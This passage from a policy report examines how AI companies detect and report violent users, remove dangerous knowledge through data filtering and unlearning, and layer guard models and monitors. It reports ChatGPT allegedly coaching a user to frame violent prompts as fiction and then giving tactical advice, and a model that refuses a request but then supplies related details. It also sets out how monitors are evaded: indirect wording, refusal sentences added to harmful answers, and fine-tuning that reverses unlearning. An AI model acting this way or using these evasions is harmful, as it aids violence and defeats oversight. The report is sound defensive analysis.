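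OpenAI has confirmed much of this. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that human reviewers had considered whether the account broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral. According to the Journal, OpenAI also weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause people and their families.

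So the automated detection worked and the case reached human reviewers, but people dispute the decision that followed. British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California, and *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports the province's allegation that the review team recommended a referral and the leadership refused. This goes further than the Journal's account, in which only some employees wanted one. If the whole team recommended it, the leaders overruled the people who knew the case best, whereas a split team would have left them with a difficult choice between two defensible views. No court has tested the allegation, and OpenAI has refused to give the province the chat records. It has also asked the court to dismiss dozens of related claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia.

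The shooter later opened a second account. O'Leary writes that OpenAI has a system for finding banned users who return, but discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) describes a Mother Jones article based on undisclosed sources. The article alleges that ChatGPT told the user of the second account to present violent prompts as fictional or hypothetical, and then gave tactical advice. OpenAI had not responded to requests for comment on the article when The Canadian Press published its report.

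If that account is accurate, a fiction label got past the model's training, as it did in some of Anthropic's tests. The best reason to doubt the label was the user's earlier ban, but the model had no record of it because OpenAI had not connected the two accounts. A ban alone may therefore do little about intent, because the user can return on another account and the company can no longer monitor the person it was worried about.

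### How the referral rules changed

The old threshold for referral required a risk to be imminent, and the attack was still eight months away. Better reviewers could not have fixed this flaw in the rule. The earlier a safeguard detects someone moving towards violence, the less likely the case is to meet such a test.

OpenAI says it has since made its criteria more flexible. Mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases, and reviewers can refer a user even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary says the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025 under the new rules. But OpenAI still said in its April description of the process that it notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk. This wording has barely changed, so the difference depends on how reviewers interpret it.

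O'Leary wrote in a letter dated 26 February that OpenAI had begun working with experts on the criteria "several months ago". Global News asked when the changes took effect and did not get an answer. If the new rules were in place before the shooting, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned for violence, and might have found this one. Any company that loosens its referral rules should review its old cases, at least those that divided its staff.

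O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of the thresholds that OpenAI's automated systems use. In April, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in a letter for not alerting the authorities (Fortune, 2026).

### When a company should report a user

OpenAI refers very few people. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them* cites a Wall Street Journal report that puts the usual number at 15 to 30 cases a year. For a service with 500 million users, that would be about one person in every 17 to 33 million. The Inshorts article also says that some employees wanted more referrals, while the legal team argued for users' privacy.

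Reporting many more people would produce mostly false reports. Suppose 50 of those 500 million users will attack someone in the next year after discussing the attack with the chatbot. If the company, after careful human review, reports 80% of them and 1 in 100,000 of everyone else, the police will receive 40 correct reports and about 5,000 false ones.

That could still be worthwhile. If a correct report prevents the attack one time in ten, and an average attack kills three people, the reports save 12 lives a year, or one for every 420 reports. Police visits are also risky, especially when officers arrive armed and expect violence. If one visit in 10,000 led to a death, 420 visits would cause about 0.04 deaths for each life saved.

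If the company skips the human review and reports every automated flag, it catches 95% of the attackers but also reports 1 in 1,000 of everyone else, which is 500,000 people. Saving one life would then take about 35,000 reports, and at the same rate the visits would cause 3.5 deaths for each life saved.

All these figures are invented, and the rate at which reports prevent attacks is the most uncertain. On these figures, though, reporting more people could save lives across a wide range between 30 and half a million referrals a year, and reporting is defensible only with human review.

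British Columbia argues that one call to the police could have prevented the shooting, which is possible. The police already knew the shooter, had visited the home several times over mental-health concerns, and had temporarily removed guns from it. I think it's more likely that another warning would have made a difference than that it would have changed little, because the police could have combined the conversations with what they knew about the guns and the earlier visits, which OpenAI could not do.

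A report that means little to a company may mean much more to someone who holds the other half of the evidence.

Reporting users to the police also harms the civil liberties of people the police never visit. To find one dangerous user, a company has to scan everyone's conversations and let staff read some of them. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes the anger when OpenAI disclosed that it did this. People who expect to be reported may stop mentioning violent thoughts, as they may with suicidal ones. Mistakes would probably also affect some groups more than others, since a filter may misclassify slang, dark humour or a language it handles badly.

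Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, says in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) that cases like Tumbler Ridge expose the risk of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. Companies do have mixed motives, because referrals can alarm their customers and reveal what their product told a dangerous person. But a law that punishes only missed reports could push them too far the other way. The safest policy for a company would then be to send the police everything, which did the most harm in the example above.

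Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues that companies should be open about how they make these decisions rather than make more police reports. Openness would help with either policy, because nobody outside a company can judge its threshold without knowing how many people meet it and what happens to them.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page records 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, thousands of times the reported rate of police referrals for violence. Reporting on this scale is possible because an abuse image is illegal whoever holds it. A description of a shooting is usually legal, so a reviewer has to judge the person as well as the text.

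OpenAI's rules also treat danger to others differently from danger to oneself. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* explains that OpenAI can report threats to others to the police, but directs users who express suicidal intent to professional help. Some people are a danger both to others and to themselves. The Tumbler Ridge shooter, for example, died of an apparently self-inflicted injury after years of involvement with police and mental-health professionals.

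Governments may settle some of this by law. The Logic reports that Canadian ministers threatened to write changes into planned bills on privacy and online harms if OpenAI did not act quickly, and British Columbia's attorney general has since asked for changes to the Criminal Code. In the United States, Florida has sued OpenAI and opened a separate criminal investigation over a shooting at Florida State University. The accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. A good law would set the threshold for reporting by how serious and credible a threat is, drop the requirement that an attack be imminent, and protect a company that carefully decides not to report.

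## Removing dangerous knowledge from a model

Refusals, classifiers and account reviews leave dangerous knowledge inside the model and are meant to control who gets it. Capability removal takes the knowledge out, so that even a successful jailbreak would produce little of use. It can only work well if the harm depends on specific facts that a developer can separate from the other knowledge the model needs. This is true of some weapons, but much less often of self-harm or violent writing.

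### Filtering and unlearning

*Filtering* happens before training. The developer scores every document in the training data, drops those on the dangerous subject and trains the model on the rest. Correcting a mistake can mean training the model again, which is extremely expensive for a leading model.

*Unlearning* starts with a model that has already learned the material. One well-known method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), uses a "forget" set of texts about the dangerous subject and a "retain" set about other things. It adjusts the model's weights to reduce

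loss = (average over forget texts of ‖h(x) − c·u‖²) + α × (average over retain texts of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²)

h(x) is the model's activations at one layer when it reads text x, and h₀(x) is the original model's activations at that layer for the same text. The vector u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far the activations should move along it, and α sets how much weight the retain texts get. The first term pushes the activations for dangerous text towards something meaningless, and the second penalises any change in the activations for ordinary text.

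After this training, a question about a dangerous virus produces noise at the chosen layer, and later layers can't turn noise into a good answer. But most of the weights that stored the facts may be unchanged. If someone then fine-tunes the model on a little virology, the quickest way to reduce its errors is to restore the original activations, which can also bring back facts the new text never mentioned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes a similar view, that safety fine-tuning in general is a "wrapper" around capabilities that remain intact. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning.

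### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public test of filtering. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in how the researchers had filtered the training data, so differences in what they learned should come from the filtering.

The filter had two stages:

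1. A blocklist of about 6,000 terms picked out documents containing at least two of them. More than 90% of documents passed without further checks.
2. A small language model, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the ones that the blocklist had picked out and decided which to drop.

The blocklist is a text search, so it takes very little computation. The second stage used an estimated 0.83% of the computation needed to train the model. The researchers also tried removing everything the blocklist caught. Their "strong" filter did this throughout training and removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase. The "weak" filter did the same in the main phase but used both stages for the last 50 billion tokens, where it removed about 5% of documents instead of 9%.

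To measure what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer on the original test scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a second version in which the model scored each possible answer without seeing the others.

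The filtered models did little better than chance on the second version. The weak filter caused no noticeable loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading. *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account by EleutherAI, which led the project, reports that the strong filter slightly reduced general knowledge. The effect is surprisingly small given how much text was removed, much of it harmless. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the project's biology classifier is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of what it flags is hazardous.

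The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific papers, the same collection that the test's subject matter came from. The filtered models improved but still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one. By contrast, a model protected by *circuit breaking*, a relative of RMU that scrambles the activations for dangerous text, returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small amount of fine-tuning.

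Circuit breaking also failed when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. These articles were not about biological threats and could hardly have taught it the answers, so the knowledge must already have been in the model. Fine-tuning on the same articles had no such effect on the filtered models. This is the study's clearest evidence that filtering prevents learning, whereas circuit breaking mostly hides what a model has learned.

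Resisting 305 million tokens of fine-tuning is much less impressive as a barrier to a determined attacker. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost roughly $100 if each chip rents for $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing time, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That would be a serious obstacle for an amateur, but a much smaller one for a state programme with its own virologists. EleutherAI therefore claims only that filtering makes a model tamper-resistant, and doesn't expect it to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data.

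### Putting the missing facts in the prompt

A model that didn't learn a fact in training can still use it if it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models with and without the abstracts. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they were given it.

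Circuit breaking did better on this test, because it disrupts the model's processing of the subject wherever the facts come from. Combining it with filtering protected against several kinds of attack better than either did alone. But when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract, every combination failed.

The researchers point out that if a search tool can find the information, the user could find it without the model, so the model may add little. This is persuasive when the user only needs a fact, but less so when the task is to read twenty papers, notice that two of them disagree and work out which method suits the available equipment. A filtered model with strong general abilities might do that well, but the test did not measure it because each answer was in a single short passage.

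The same weakness can be useful to a company that runs its own model. The company could give vetted scientists a filtered model connected to a database of dual-use research, and give everyone else the model without the database.

### Anthropic's results and a finer filter

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe an Anthropic experiment that covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Filtering lowered accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so filtering cut the margin above chance by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The filtered models showed no significant loss in general knowledge, coding or prose.

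The result suggests that filtering is possible for subjects other than biology. But the unfiltered model was already failing the test, so a fall of 2.9 points is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a model that knows the subject well. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

The researchers' best classifier on test documents written by a language model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions. But when they added it as a second check on real training data, the trained model's harmful knowledge went up slightly instead of down. A developer therefore can't rely on a filter's score on artificial examples, and may have to train a model on the filtered data to find out whether the filter works.

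Removing whole documents can discard a lot of harmless text, because a long article may contain only one dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed individual tokens from the training data. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the rest of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. With document filtering, the equivalent figure was about a 30th. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams and lost a little knowledge of biology.

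### Confining knowledge to parts that a developer can delete

Any filter will miss some documents, and a model learns from whatever gets through. Shilov and colleagues instead propose reserving a small part of the network for the dangerous subject. Only this part learns from documents labelled as dangerous. When the model trains on a document labelled as safe, the reserved part is switched off. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

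This also helps with documents that nobody labelled. Once the reserved part has started to specialise, it responds most strongly to similar text, so it absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled documents. In a test with small models trained on English and Spanish stories, the researchers left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 1 million Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled text.

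The researchers also removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, then measured how much fine-tuning restored it. After RMU, 13 million tokens of biology were enough. After the reserved part was deleted, it took 92 million, about two-thirds as much biology as the original training data contained, so the model was relearning the subject almost from scratch. A strict filter did equally well but also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The new method needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general ability.

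*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a separate module to the network for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. A module always learns from text on its own subject, while the shared part of the network learns from that text only some of the time. The developer can then switch each module on or off, which gives 16 versions of the model from one training run.

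With complete labels, GRAM removed a subject about as well as filtering did, and with half the labels missing, it did much better. Roland and colleagues measure what remains by how much of its training an ordinary model needs to predict text on the subject equally well. With half the labels missing, this was 60% for GRAM and 85% for filtering. Much of the skill of predicting a virology paper is general English and general science, so the 60% overstates how much virology remains. Their fine-tuning test used a weak attack of about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than in Deep Ignorance.

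Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so. Developers who have already trained a model would need another method. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes one that moves dangerous knowledge within a finished model into "experts", parts of the network that process only some of the text, and then deletes those experts. Deletion alone left 30.5 to 36.6 points of biothreat test performance in the rest of the network, and removing it took a further clean-up step. It therefore seems harder to separate knowledge after training than to keep it separate from the start.

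### Whether removal will work on frontier models

All these models are far smaller than the ones people use, but the trend with size is encouraging so far. Rathi and Radford found that filtering had a larger effect at each successive size from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues found the same up to 5 billion. A likely reason is that small models mostly learn general language, which they can get from any text, while larger ones learn more about specific subjects and so lose more when a subject is missing.

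The trend could reverse, as Rathi and Radford acknowledge, if a very capable model can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. Suppose the training data contain 100,000 dangerous documents and the filter catches 98%, so the model still trains on 2,000. If the developer collects ten times as much data of the same kind, the model trains on 20,000, and a larger model also learns more from each. A model may need very little text to learn a skill. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, some of which quoted a sentence or two of French, and researchers could then get basic French out of it.

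A capable model might also work out what the filter removed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter has correctly approved. Models of Fable 5's class could predict viral shell assembly without training for the task. This ability seems to come from general knowledge of proteins, so a filter that dropped only weapons protocols would probably not have removed it.

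Search is a more immediate problem, because today's models routinely look things up and the open-book test suggests that a filtered model would make good use of what it found. The problem is less serious when a company runs the model itself. The company controls the search tool, and a model that has to find and reason through unfamiliar material produces much more text for a classifier to check. Rathi and Radford expect filtering to remain useful for this reason, even if large models can overcome it. Removal would then strengthen the other defences but couldn't replace them.

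### Removal for weapons

The case for removal is strongest for weapons because so little of what a model learns is dangerous in that way. Marshall and colleagues propose excluding only their highest-risk tier of data from training, and they describe that tier as a tiny share of biomedical knowledge. Few users would lose anything useful if a model couldn't explain how to evade the checks that DNA suppliers carry out.

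Removal is much harder for the dual-use tier. A model without knowledge of virus engineering can't help an attacker with it, but it also can't help a vaccine laboratory, even one whose credentials the developer has carefully checked. To serve the laboratory, the developer would need a second model or a removable module containing that knowledge. This is a disadvantage compared with a classifier, which a company can loosen for one customer in minutes.

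Roland and colleagues warn that a dangerous ability may be impossible to remove cleanly by any method if it overlaps heavily with a useful one. Making home-made explosives could be an example, since it relies on common chemistry found in textbooks, safety guidance and news reports.

### Removal for self-harm

A model needs to know which medicines are dangerous in order to warn people about them, and to recognise an emergency when someone in distress mentions how many tablets they have taken. The same facts could also make an answer harmful, and they appear throughout ordinary medical writing.

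Rathi and Radford's experiment suggests what would go wrong, although they chose medicine only as a stand-in. They asked their filtered models common health questions, and an AI judge found the answers at least ten times less correct than an unfiltered model's. One answer said that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. A model like this would alarm healthy people, and it would be no help to someone who had taken an overdose.

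The filtered models could still recognise that a text was medical, but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. If the same happened with suicide, a model might recognise the subject but fail to distinguish a bereaved parent from someone with a plan. Rathi and Radford also found that models trained with token removal learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as unfiltered ones. More reliable refusal would be valuable for questions about weapons, but much less so for questions about self-harm.

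Filtering out medical or technical information also wouldn't prevent the many bad replies that contain no dangerous facts, such as agreeing with a suicidal user that nothing will get better. A developer could try removing text that encourages suicide from the training data, but the evidence on toxic text suggests that this might make the model worse at recognising and resisting such encouragement.

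### Removal for violent text

Violent writing depends more on general language skill than on any set of facts. A model that can write a quarrel between neighbours or a campaign speech can also write a threat or a recruitment speech for an extremist group. Removing every violent document from the training data would take out much of the history, journalism and fiction, and the model would still be able to write threats and recruitment speeches.

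Bengio and colleagues mention research on removing a whole concept, such as "violence", from a model's internal representations. Complete removal would harm people who need a model to understand violence, including moderators and anyone asking whether a message they received is a threat. People who know how to fine-tune a model can often reverse the removal.

Attack planning is partly an exception. Filtering the training data might remove the rarer technical details about weapons. But a target's address or daily routine usually comes from the user or a web search, so filtering would do little to keep it from the model.

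### Why some toxic training data can help

The November 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues suggests that filtering works better against help with weapons than against offensive text. This suggestion combines the results of two separate studies rather than a direct comparison. The evidence on weapons comes from *Deep Ignorance*, and the evidence on offensive text comes from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), by Li, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg. The two studies used different models, data and tests, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still lists the effect of filtering on different harm categories as an open question.

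Li and colleagues trained models of about a billion parameters on different mixtures of clean and toxic text. Models trained on more toxic text initially produced more toxic writing, but they also represented toxicity more distinctly from other concepts. Techniques for suppressing toxicity then removed more of it from these models, with less damage to their other abilities.

The study found, as many earlier ones did, that filtering reduces offensive text in a model that gets no further training. But a model trained on little toxic text is harder to correct with further training. Almost every public chatbot gets further training, so the second result matters more to developers.

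In a second project, Maini and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data and then fine-tuned for safety were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on those models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning. A few examples of bad behaviour in the prompt were also enough to get past the models' safeguards.

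O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference is between knowledge and *propensities*, meaning tendencies to behave in certain ways. A model can learn a laboratory protocol only from the few documents that contain it, but it can learn to be insulting from almost any text, since the words and grammar are everywhere. Rathi and Radford give a related explanation. A model can learn to refuse medical questions by separating words it has seen in training from words it hasn't, but it has already seen all the words in a toxic sentence, used in other ways.

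Both explanations fit the results, but neither is proven. The method of filtering also matters. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, models learned refusals poorly and rejected many ordinary requests when whole documents were removed from their training data. Filtering can therefore make a model harder to correct, even when it targets knowledge.

If the explanation is right, extremist propaganda is closer to toxic text than to virology. A model trained on some of it should be better at recognising a recruitment speech when a user presents it as homework. Developers would do better to keep a limited amount in the training data and teach the model how to respond to it. The evidence comes from small models and offensive language, so it is still a guess that the same holds for propaganda or for text that encourages suicide.

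### Models that anyone can download

Removing dangerous knowledge matters most for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, because it is the only protection that remains in every copy. Users can leave out the classifiers and train away the refusals, and they may lose the refusals by accident while adapting the model to a harmless task. If the developer discovers a mistake, it can't recall the copies.

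At least one large developer, OpenAI, says it filtered the training data for its open-weight model to remove harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on Deep Ignorance, complained in the same article that companies reveal almost nothing about such work. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mention filtering say precisely what they removed or how they measured the effect. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company's filter is closer to the one in Deep Ignorance or to a short list of banned words.

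GRAM could make this easier for a company that sells access to a model and also wants to release it. The company could keep the virology module for vetted customers and delete it from the public version. Bengio and colleagues still call the safeguards for open-weight models immature. An attacker with a downloaded copy can combine fine-tuning with a search tool, and that combination defeated every defence in Deep Ignorance.

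Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the next model's training data will not change the copies that people already have of permissive open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V3.1. The benefit is limited to the dangerous knowledge the new model would have added, so filtering is most valuable for the most capable open models and should start before they are trained.

People at risk of self-harm seldom modify the model themselves. They are more likely to use a companion app that another company built on a downloaded model, perhaps after fine-tuning it to be more affectionate. That company decides whether the app has a crisis classifier or any way to reach a human, and the original developer cannot make up for the lack of these safeguards through its choice of training data.

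## How much of the defence the categories can share

A small company that builds a companion app on a downloaded model has to supply its own safeguards. It could install one general guard model far more easily than a weapons classifier, a crisis detector and a review process for threats. Large developers can afford all three, but they also save money and effort on every part the categories share.

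### The case for one system

A single system has only one setting per platform that someone can leave off by mistake. Anthropic's contractor platforms ran without biology classifiers for eleven months. A company with six separate filters on ten platforms would have sixty such settings to check. Each filter also needs its own training data, red-teaming and tuning, and may need them again when the main model changes. A team with one filter can spend all its testing time on it.

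A general system may also cope with harms that nobody planned for. A filter trained only on weapons and self-harm hasn't been trained to catch a question about tampering with a neighbour's brakes. Research on models' internals suggests that a more general judgement exists. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found that each had its own direction in the model's activations. But pushing the activations along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. The paper attributes this to a common core, with smaller category-specific parts that shape the style of the refusal.

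Separate filters can also leave gaps. Suppose a question about a poison has a 40% chance of coming from someone suicidal and a 40% chance of coming from someone planning a murder. If each filter acts only above 50%, neither acts, even though there is an 80% chance that the person is one or the other. A filter that scored harm in general would catch the request.

Some evidence suggests that detecting harm is easier than categorising it. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026), da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues trained small classifiers to sort prompts into seven harm categories. The classifiers were much worse at choosing the right category than at recognising that a prompt was harmful. When they misclassified a harmful prompt, they usually labelled it safe instead of putting it in the wrong category. Gaps between categories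 would produce this pattern, but so would a simple failure to recognise harm.

### The case against

In the earlier examples, about 1 in 5,300 weapons flags and 1 in 5,600 violence flags were correct, yet the developer should block the requests flagged for weapons and answer those flagged for violence. No single cut-off on the probability of harm can sensibly make both decisions, because the probabilities are almost equal and only the severity differs. A developer could multiply each probability by the severity of the harm and apply one cut-off to the result, but that amounts to setting a separate probability cut-off for each category.

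Using one action for every category works even less well. Under the losses assumed earlier, refusing is the best response to a likely attacker but never to a person at risk. A guard that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" doesn't give the rest of the system enough information to choose the right response.

A filter shared by every category is also a single point of failure, because a jailbreak published for one category may work on all the others. Developers usually respond by adding more layers of defence, so the value of a shared system depends partly on whether those layers fail on the same requests.

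### How correlated errors weaken a second layer

For two layers that check the same request and miss harmful requests at rates p₁ and p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share that both miss as

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the layers always miss the same requests. The table applies the formula to two layers that each miss 10%.

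| Correlation (ρ) | Harmful requests that both layers miss | Share of the first layer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.43 | 4.9% | 51% |
| 0.62 | 6.6% | 34% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A second layer still helps at a correlation of 0.43, but it halves the number of misses instead of cutting it to a tenth.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured a correlation of about this size. The study tested safeguards that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent takes them. It used 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5%. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. A set of 174 fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4%, more than either judge.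 Yet the rules and one of the judges both missed only 1.3%, almost exactly the rate expected if their mistakes were independent.

A less accurate layer can therefore add more protection than a more accurate one if it works differently. Improving a layer may also add no protection overall. When Yang added rules for cloud computing, the rules alone missed 20% fewer actions, but any group of three judges would already have stopped every additional action the rules caught. The actions tested were not deliberate attacks, though, and an attacker who knew the rules could avoid triggering them. Fixed rules would also work poorly for suicide or threats, where the worrying message may contain no unusual words.

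Layers can fail together because their designs are similar, but also because some requests are easier to get answered whatever safeguard is in place. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards on an open model, adapting the attack to each. Harmful requests that got past one safeguard often got past others. But two separate runs of the attack on the unprotected model also agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards was clearly more correlated than that.

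Extra layers also add false positives. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that seven safeguards together refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with the 60% they would have expected from tests of each safeguard alone.

### Monitors that catch what the model already refuses

A monitor adds protection only when it catches a request that the model would have answered. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested this with 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. Each request had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. Two AI judges checked that all three versions asked for the same thing, and two people confirmed this on a sample.

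The study gave each version to Google's open model Gemma 4 31B eight times and counted it as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 12 of the blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them when they were worded more softly. For 86% of these, two automated graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful.

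The study then ran four guard models on the requests, with each guard set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. The last column shows the share of refused requests that a guard caught, divided by the share of answered requests that it caught.

| Guard | Blunt requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged | Indirect requests caught, if the model refused | Indirect requests caught, if the model answered | Missed, of the 344 | Ratio for violence and weapons (indirect) |
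|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 15% | 26% | 4% | 321 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 40% | 55% | 26% | 245 | 4.6 |
| WildGuard | 99% | 54% | 63% | 47% | 177 | 1.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 59% | 63% | 55% | 153 | 1.1 |

Llama Guard 3 would score very well on a test of blunt requests, but it missed 93% of the requests that the model it protected was least able to handle safely on its own.

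The pattern held in all eight harm categories. With the four guards pooled, the ratio was 1.88 for misinformation, 1.84 for violence and weapons, 1.78 for hate and harassment, 1.54 for sexual content, 1.27 for both fraud and illegal goods, 1.18 for cybersecurity and 1.13 for everything else. The choice of guard mattered more than the category, since the ratio for violence and weapons ranged from 1.1 to 17.1 from one guard to another. These results suggest a common weakness that a developer might be able to fix once for several categories.

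However, the evidence has large gaps for this report's categories. The study combined violence with weapons and has no separate result for self-harm. The AI model that rewrote the requests refused 29 of them, mostly about biology, so the most dangerous weapons requests are largely missing.

Adding a second monitor helped little. The best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone, but the pair flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts. With a looser threshold, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116 at that same rate. When Karne held the pair to 1%, it missed 163. It would still have missed 149 if the two monitors' mistakes had been independent, so most of the shortfall came from making each monitor less sensitive to keep false positives down.

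Probes that read the model's activations had the same weakness. This seems to conflict with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that a probe and an external classifier complement each other, but the tests differed. Karne's monitors read only the request, while Anthropic's also read the answer, which may be plainly dangerous even when the request is vague. Anthropic also trained its probe on a single subject. So reading the answer is probably a better remedy than adding another monitor for requests.

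Training on different wordings also helped. Qwen3Guard caught 24% of the indirect requests that the model answered in a held-out set. After training on all three versions of other harmful requests, it caught 98%, but it also flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect language. Adding harmless requests in the same three styles to the training data cut those false positives to 1.1%, and the guard still caught 89% of the harmful requests.

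Some attempts to reduce over-refusal made the guard much worse at catching indirectly worded harmful requests. When Karne trained it on harmful requests in their original wording, along with many harmless requests that only sounded dangerous, it caught just 4% of the indirect harmful ones. Most of the harmless examples were indirectly worded, so the guard apparently learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of safety. A developer who adds innocent crime-fiction prompts to a shared guard's training data could similarly make it worse at catching disguised weapons requests.

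### Guards that treat refusal wording as safe

Guards that do read the answer can have a different weakness. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (August 2026) tested nine guards from six families. They added a sentence such as "I cannot fulfill your request" to harmful answers and left the harmful part unchanged.

WildGuard normally caught 67% of the harmful answers in this test. Adding a refusal sentence to the start changed the classification from harmful to harmless for up to 37.7% of the harmful answers, counting the most effective of three refusal sentences for each answer. An attacker who could choose the best sentence would therefore reduce the share caught to about 30%. Unrelated sentences, such as one about the capital of France, changed the classification for only 0.7%.

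The training data offer a likely explanation. Feng and colleagues found 10,651 refusals of harmful requests in WildGuard's training set, all labelled "unharmful". A guard could therefore do well in training by recognising refusals without reading the rest of the answer. Two guards trained on a more varied collection of safe answers, including redirections and explanations of harm, changed their verdicts in about 5% of cases, close to the rate for unrelated sentences.

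This weakness matters even without an attacker. Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes refused an explicit request and then gave closely related practical details. A guard with this weakness could pass those answers, so the trained response and the guard would fail together. The risk is probably greatest for self-harm and drugs, where a good answer often declines one thing and helps with another, so the guard has to judge what follows the refusal.

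The weakness is at least partly fixable. In seven guards, Feng and colleagues found and suppressed a small set of internal components that produced the shortcut. This cut the average rate of changed verdicts from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the guards remained about as good at recognising harmful answers and real refusals.

### One guard with several policies

Different harm categories can share a guard even if each needs its own rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an open guard that takes a written policy and a piece of text and reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. A company could give it one policy for weapons and another for self-harm, and change either without retraining the guard.

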